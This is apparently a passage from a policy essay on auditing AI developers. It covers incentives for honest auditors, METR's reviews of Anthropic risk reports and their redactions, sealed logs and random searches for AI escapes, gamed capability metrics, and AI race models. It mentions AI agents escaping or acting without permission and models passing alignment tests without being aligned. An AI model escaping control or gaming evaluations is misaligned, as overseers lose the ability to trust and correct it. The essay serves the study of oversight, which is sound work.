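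Average emissions also fell at factories under the new rules, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut theirs the most. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for those far above the limit. Honest audits gave these factories a reason to pollute less because the regulator was willing to act on the results.

Duflo and colleagues assigned factories at random, so they can be confident that the new rules as a whole caused these changes. They cannot say how much each rule contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The accuracy bonus began a year later, and the researchers found some evidence that it helped separately, but that evidence does not come from random assignment.

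There are good reasons to think that rechecks, random assignment and a fee high enough to cover the measurements depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still win more business. An auditor whose fee does not cover the measurements has a reason to skip them, whoever assigned the work.

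### China's automatic air monitors

An instrument can sometimes replace the auditor. Chinese local governments used to report their own air quality, although the central government judged them partly on the results. In the 2010s the central government introduced monitoring stations that sent it their readings automatically. In 2022 the economists Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compared the pollution cities reported just before and after the switch. Reported levels of PM10, a kind of fine dust, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

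Cities made the switch on different dates, so neither the weather nor a national trend can easily explain the jump. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that people had protected themselves too little because of the old figures.

Even if nobody can alter an instrument's readings, they can be misleading if someone tampers with what it measures. Some officials who could no longer change the readings from air monitors altered the air reaching them instead. In Xi'an they blocked the monitors' inlets with cotton gauze, and in Linfen they did the same and also had water sprayed at the stations. Courts convicted people in both cities.

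### Who selects, pays and checks AI auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company also aims to hold a meeting of independent board members by then to review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

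The accord commits companies to "hire" an auditor, so each will presumably choose and pay its own, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The published deadlines include no outside check on the auditors' work. In some ways the accord is weaker than Gujarat's old rules, under which a factory that submitted no audit risked closure.

US financial auditing offers a partial model. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board that inspects the auditors of public companies and can fine or ban them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the auditors now have to worry that the board will also review their work.

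The fear of being caught is more likely to make an auditor report an incident if it has a lot of other business to lose. Suppose an auditor has six AI developers as clients, expects to earn $10 million from each in future, and discovers an AI escape at Developer A. If it reports the escape, A will replace it, and it will lose $10 million. If it stays quiet, there is a 20% chance that a recheck will expose it and cost it all six clients, which makes its average loss $12 million, so it reports the escape.

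If developer A were the auditor's only client, staying quiet would cost the auditor just $2 million on average, so it would hide the escape. Randomly assigning auditors to developers would solve this problem more directly, because A could not replace its auditor for reporting the escape.

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the nonprofit METR would get access similar to an employee's. The company is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

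These are sensible standards, but Anthropic both sets them and picks the evaluators. Accenture also formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses use Claude. A firm of Accenture's size does not depend on Anthropic, but the partnership gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

### What METR saw and what the public saw

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models up to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarizes it. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

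Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supported the misalignment rating by arguing that the company's models probably lacked strong abilities to act in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if the report was wrong.

METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic announced that month, and describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

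METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The low rating may not last long, since it depends on limited capabilities and Anthropic keeps training more capable models.

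The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring, and could not have known this without METR.

METR had wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and saw extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

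| | October review of misalignment | November assessment of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| What Anthropic could remove | Anything, including the whole review | Any non-public information |
| What it removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

An auditor with better access can reach better conclusions, but the public then has to take more of them on trust. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This right is useful because readers at least know when important evidence is missing.

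Redactions do not always remove important information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

Private access can also reveal statements that are true but incomplete. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate only slightly under 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks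 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Doubts about METR's independence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Unlike embedded evaluators, bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

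SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

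METR's record is better than these ties suggest. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Its October review was also critical, although Anthropic could have blocked it. But an evaluator that depends on a company's permission may still hold back some criticisms, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

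The company's control has weakened since then. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact details and end the arrangement. A law that gave auditors a fixed term and a right of access would remove its power to end the arrangement.

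Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. Assigning evaluators at random from a varied list would help with both complaints, since neither a developer nor a critic could choose the evaluator. But few organizations have the skills. An AI regulator might struggle to find five, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year.

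### The government's own testing centre

A government laboratory could recheck the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. In the US, the obvious candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. But according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

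The White House negotiated the accord with the developers, so it has a stake in the accord looking successful. Staff who report to it may feel pressure to soften a bad result, or to publicize one about a company that has fallen out of favour. Even if they resist, customers will have reason to question a favourable result.

The colleges in Gujarat had no such stake. Congress could give the centre's director a fixed term and require the centre to send its results to the developer, the White House and a congressional committee on the same day. Congress could also ask a testing body in another country to repeat some of the tests.

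### How random audits and sealed logs raise the chance of detection

Without a fine or a safe harbour, Developer A reports its escape only if the chance of discovery is at least one in three. At present it is one in ten. Suppose an auditor picks some weeks of the year at random and searches all of A's logs from those weeks. If the logs are complete, the auditor finds 80% of the escapes in the weeks it searches, and if they are patchy, only 20%. When the auditor searches a share *w* of the year and finds a share *e* of the escapes there, the total chance of discovery is:

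q = 1 − 0.9(1 − we)

| Rules for A | Chance of discovery needed | Weeks to search with complete logs | Weeks to search with patchy logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine or safe harbour | 33.3% | 17 | More than a year has |
| $20 million fine for concealment | 25% | 11 | 44 |
| Safe harbour that saves A $12 million | 13.3% | 3 | 10 |

Good logs help as much as adding many more auditors, and a safe harbour reduces the auditors' work further. Random searches are a poor way to count rare escapes, but even a few searches can change a developer's decision about what to report, because it does not know which weeks the auditor will pick. Random crop cuts, which measure yield by harvesting randomly chosen plots, protect harvest figures for a similar reason.

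The auditor should draw the weeks to search only after A's deadline for reporting has passed. Otherwise, if A learned that the auditor had drawn the week of its escape, it could report the escape just before the search and claim protection.

A duty to keep logs is of limited use if the developer can edit them. A developer can seal a log by having a computer calculate a short code from each new entry and the code before it, then sending the latest code to an outside body every hour. If somebody later changes an entry, every code after it changes and no longer matches the ones the outside body holds. The codes reveal nothing about what the log contains, so the developer gives up almost no secrecy by sealing it.

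A sealed log shows that nobody has changed an entry since the developer sent the entry's code, but not that the entry was true or that the agent's actions were logged at all. A developer could run a risky test on a computer that keeps no log. An auditor could look for such gaps by comparing the logs with records kept by others, such as the company that rents the developer its computers.

### Developers' objections

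Developers object most strongly that audits expose trade secrets. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The concern is fair, and a faster race could be dangerous. But a developer could use the same argument to withhold almost any embarrassing detail, so someone else should test it. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage and judged the redactions against four criteria. A regulator could do this routinely and order the release of anything the developer had no good reason to withhold.

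Auditors also give thieves another way to get developers' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data that it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. An auditor that held several developers' secrets would be a much more tempting target.

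Anthropic gives METR's staff company hardware and office space so that Anthropic's secrets can stay on its own machines. This makes the secrets harder to steal, but METR has to rely on Anthropic's equipment to investigate Anthropic. Keeping a sealed record of all the auditors' searches, with a copy held elsewhere, would make interference easier to detect.

Outside testers can cause incidents as well as find them. All four serious incidents that Anthropic had disclosed by September happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A setup error had connected the tests to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. This risk is lower for auditors who only read logs than for those who run new tests, but both groups should have to report their own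 incidents.

Logs may also contain customers' private conversations, which an auditor has no general right to read. Auditors could start with logs from training and testing, where many of the known escapes happened and no customer was involved. For logs of ordinary use, software could remove names before an auditor sees a sample.

A deeper objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit AI risk. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports widespread questions about the state of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies rarely make precise claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove. A model may score well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to pass them. Cotra would rather have companies publish their evidence so that many researchers can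 argue about it and develop standards.

This is a strong argument against treating an auditor's overall rating as proof that a model is safe. In its October review, for example, METR agreed with Anthropic's rating but doubted the methods behind it. But the argument is much weaker for incident reports. An auditor does not need a theory of misalignment to check whether a log is complete, whether the developer searched it, and whether an agent connected to an outside computer on March 3. Regulators could require audits of these facts now and treat overall risk ratings as opinions, published with as much of the evidence as possible.

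## Capability reports and the race between developers

An auditor can check a log to see whether an agent connected to an outside computer, but no log lists everything a model can do. Regulators therefore depend heavily on developers' own tests. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that nothing can replace those tests, because a developer's researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders. But those researchers work for a company that wants some readers to see a high result and others to see a low one.

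### Pressure in both directions

A strong capability result pleases investors and alarms regulators, and it may also spur rivals on by showing them that an advance is possible. A developer's own safety commitments also give it a reason to want low results. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers delay or pause training if a test result is worrying enough. This is sensible, but it means a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can delay a product. They also advise developers not to promise investors a release date, because that makes a delay harder to accept.

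Under the formula for false harvest reports, a developer would add (b − t)/k to its model's true score, where b is what it gains from investors for each extra point, t is what it loses to regulation for each extra point, and k reflects how risky it is to lie. Suppose the true score is 60, b is 3, t is 2, and k is 0.2. If the developer could report separately to each audience, it would report 75 to investors and 50 to regulators. If it had to give both the same report, the two pressures would partly cancel and it would report 65.

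The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a speaker who addresses two audiences at once can sometimes be credible when neither audience would believe a private message. The pressures from the two audiences will rarely cancel exactly, but an AI regulator could still ask a developer for whatever it has told its investors and customers, and ask it to explain any differences from what it told the regulator.

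### Understating a capability without lying

Suppose a model breaks into a mock bank network on 5% of its attempts. If its developer tries only ten times, there is a 60% chance that every attempt fails (0.95¹⁰). If they all do, the developer can truthfully report that the model never got in. With 100 attempts, the chance that they all fail drops to 0.6%.

Ten failures out of ten are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. At the usual 95% confidence level, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26%. After 100 failures out of 100, that limit falls to 3%. Even 3% may be too high, because an attacker can run a thousand copies of the model and needs only one to succeed.

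A capability report should give the number of attempts, the tools and time the model had, and the highest success rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence. A developer whose model failed all ten attempts at a task would have to write "up to 26%" instead of "none". This would expose weak testing, but it would not affect a developer that refuses to test at all, so developers should also be required to test.

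### What outsiders can estimate

Governments might hope to estimate AI capabilities themselves instead of relying on developers' reports. Many have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, as a rough guide.

Anthropic showed in December 2026 how unreliable outside estimates of training compute can be. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said outsiders generally overestimated the figure. Some of these models had been among the most capable in the world, so their abilities did not come from unusually large amounts of compute. McCandlish credits much of the recent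 progress to better algorithms.

The word "most" allows exceptions. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

Compute would be a poor guide to a model's capability even if outsiders could estimate it accurately. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, took 90–99% of training compute. At that time, more compute reliably meant a stronger model. Developers have since made large improvements through later stages of training and data that other models generate, and current rules often leave out the compute used for these.

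SB 53 may not require Anthropic to report incidents involving most of its 2026 models, because they fall below the law's computing threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently. He also acknowledged that publishing the compute figures helps rivals by showing them that they could reach the same abilities with less compute.

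### Figures that are cheap to fake

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text after pretraining. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He accepted that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

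Outsiders have used capability reports to measure how fast a developer's models are improving. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

Less than two weeks later, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's figures in return. The figures covered three unreleased models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The newest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. An outsider who tested only released models would have underestimated how capable Anthropic's models were.

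The two companies' losses are not comparable. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but OpenAI measured its loss on its own computer code. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130 units, a model that divides it into 130 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that divides it into 200 has a loss of 0.65.

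Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit would give developers a reason to report a worse loss than they could achieve. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan objected that developers would give up almost nothing by doing this, because they could adjust the end of pretraining to make the loss look worse while the finished product worked just as well for customers. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think developers could game the measure, although less easily than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

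Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on the index (137 against 149). A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model.

Kaplan prefers to combine loss with the index and other measures. To lower its index score, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie. This argument is good for models already on sale but weaker for unreleased ones, because a developer can test those lightly and no customer can repeat the test.

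### Does knowing a rival's position make a race safer?

Accurate reports could still do harm if they led developers to take more risks. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build a powerful AI:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
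- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The higher e is, the more hostile the teams are.

The winner's level of safety depends on what the teams know, though it can never exceed 1:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ/(ne) |
| Only its own capability (private information) | c/(ne − e + 1) |
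| Everybody's capability (public information) | Δ/e, where Δ is the winner's lead over the next team |

The last formula comes from what the second team could gain by overtaking. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will not try to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the leader can choose safety of up to Δ/e.

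Suppose e is 0.5, Developer A's capability is 1.2 and Developer B's is 1.1. If both capabilities are public, A's lead is 0.1, so it chooses safety of 0.2 and the chance of a disaster is 80%. If each developer knows only its own capability, A chooses 0.8 and the chance is 20%. But if B's capability is 0.3 and both capabilities are public, A's lead is large enough for it to choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of a disaster is still 20%.

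Publishing capabilities therefore makes close races more dangerous and one-sided races safer. The average effect depends on μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. These are the chances of disaster for two teams when e is 0.5:

| μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
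| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Armstrong and colleagues mainly concluded that information increases the danger, and the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But real developers test their own models, so a reporting rule would usually take them from knowing only their own capability to knowing everyone's. In this example, that change makes the race safer if μ is below about 1.7 and more dangerous above that.

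The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager compared races between states under public, private and no information.

Uncertainty about who will win gives teams less reason to cut safety. Suppose luck in the two-team example can shift the difference between the scores by up to L in either direction. Two evenly matched teams that know each other's capabilities would choose no safety without luck, but with luck they choose L/e, because cutting safety a little further no longer guarantees a win. If μ and L are both 0.4, the chance of disaster is 20% with no information and about 19% with either private or public information.

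The case against publishing capabilities is strongest if a tiny lead decides the whole race. That does not describe the AI industry well at present, since several companies sell competing models and the second-best one still earns money. That could change if AI systems take over AI research and a small lead starts to grow by itself.

### An experiment on falling behind

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) analyses the choices of 338 online volunteers who played a game in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

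In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid 2 to 2.4 units a round, compared with 0.6 to 1 for safe ones. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

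A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns:

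- **The rival's last choice:** If the rival had just made an unsafe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high. This would raise a 50% chance to 65%.
- **Position in the race:** If both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. Being one step behind would raise a 50% chance to 57%.

The first result is fairly strong (p = 0.002). The second, which gives the paper its title, is fragile. It was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice. It also seems to have reversed for players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival. Because the researchers found both patterns after their predictions had failed, both need testing in a new experiment.

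The players always saw each other's choices and positions, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding them would have made the race safer. It does suggest that what rivals reveal matters, because developers may copy a competitor's caution or its corner-cutting. If so, developers could gain more from publishing verified facts about their precautions than from publishing exactly how capable their models are.

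### Ways to disclose less

A developer can report a dangerous capability without telling its rivals exactly where it stands. Four options differ in what they reveal and to whom:

| Form of report | What it reveals | Who learns it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | That a model has crossed a set line | Everyone, or the regulator | A developer near the line gains most from weak testing |
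| Delayed release | Full results, some months late | Everyone | The news may come too late to act on |
| Regulator only | Full results, immediately | The regulator | The public cannot check them, and they may leak |
| Conditional disclosure | Full results, if a rival discloses its own | The rivals that take part | The leader may refuse |

A threshold report hides how far a model is past the threshold. But if only one developer has crossed it, the others still learn that they are behind. A regulator could limit this by announcing that at least one developer has crossed the threshold, without saying which.

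Any threshold based on loss would need to be ready soon. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732 in November. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about 11 weeks.

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's better unreleased model is 0.029, or about ten weeks of progress at this speed. Rivals would therefore learn little about OpenAI's current position from results published three months late. But the public could still compare those results with released models, which would discourage lying.

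Reporting only to a regulator protects commercial secrets best, but it leaves rivals unsure of each other's capabilities, and the race model suggests that this uncertainty is sometimes more dangerous than knowing. It also helps only if the regulator acts. It would probably work better to give full results to the regulator immediately and to the public after three to six months. The regulator could shorten the delay if other developers needed a warning.

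Conditional disclosure does not require a regulator. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, 2023) models parties that can bind themselves to reveal private information only if others make suitable commitments in return, and proves that under certain conditions they can reach an efficient agreement without a mediator. The model is meant for computer programs that can inspect each other's commitments. Companies cannot inspect each other in this way, so they would need a contract, or a third party that holds both sets of results and releases them together.

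The leader may still prefer to keep its results to itself. Suppose exchanging results would earn the trailing developer $7 million and cost the leader $4 million. Once both know who is ahead, the leader will refuse. But before testing, each thinks it has an even chance of leading, so an agreement to exchange results is worth $1.5 million to each on average. Developers should therefore sign such agreements before they test.

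OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange of loss figures was an informal version of this. OpenAI shared its figures first, with no guarantee of a reply, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". According to 机器之心, some observers then called on Google to do the same.

### The proposal to report on automated research

On September 28, 2026, a group of 22 authors proposed making some capability reports compulsory. They included Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes their argument that AI systems already do a growing share of AI research and that, if each generation helps build a better one, years of progress could happen within months.

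Anthropic reported in August that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The proposal would require leading developers to report:

- how much of their AI research AI systems do
- how fast their AI is improving
- how they divide their research spending
- whether and how they use AI systems in high-stakes research decisions

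The proposal would also place auditors inside the companies, which matters because some of these figures are easy to adjust. If an engineer approves every step of an AI system's work without reading it, a developer could claim that the work is closely supervised. Investors may like high automation and regulators may fear it, so the developer could choose whichever definition suits its audience. Spending is easier to check because it leaves invoices and records of computer use.

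Some of this information is already public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for AI's share of its research, its oversight of AI agents and its use of computing power. But a company that publishes voluntarily can stop, and it decides what to leave out. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's November assessment.

A reporting duty that applied to every leading developer would help with this problem, because each would learn about its rivals' capabilities as well as revealing its own. This may be one reason senior people at two competing companies could support the same proposal. Still, a developer whose research is rapidly becoming automated may be about to pull ahead, and telling its rivals could make them speed up, so the detailed figures should go to a regulator first.

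### Disclosure between rival states

Governments may consider a rival state's success almost as bad as a disaster. In the race model with luck, raising e (how bad a team considers a rival's win, relative to a disaster) from 0.5 to 1 lowers the safety of two evenly matched teams from 0.8 to 0.4, so the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. There is also no court or regulator that can make both states report honestly.

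Not knowing a rival's capabilities can also be dangerous. In the 1960 US presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the US was well ahead. Overestimating a rival's AI could speed up a race in the same way, although an accurate report might not slow it if the rival really was ahead. A 22-author paper warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke a conflict.

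They recommend international agreements to slow progress if necessary, with tools for checking compliance ready in advance. Many proposals would check compliance by monitoring large groups of AI chips. backslashN argues that Anthropic's compute figures count against this approach, because states might build dangerous models with too few chips for inspectors to notice.

A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 such chips 100 days. A run of 10^25 would need only about 2,900 in the same time, and these would be much easier to hide. Inspectors would also need to look at what the chips were doing and test the finished models, and states will be more reluctant to allow this.

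Incident reports are a more promising place to start. In 1971 the US and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. They did not have to reveal how many weapons they had or how well those weapons worked. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, countries agreed on a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders.

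The 22 authors also call for international sharing of AI incident reports. If one state warns another that a common piece of software lets agents escape, the second state can test its own systems without trusting the first. A state has no such way to check a rival's claim that the rival's best unreleased model is weak.
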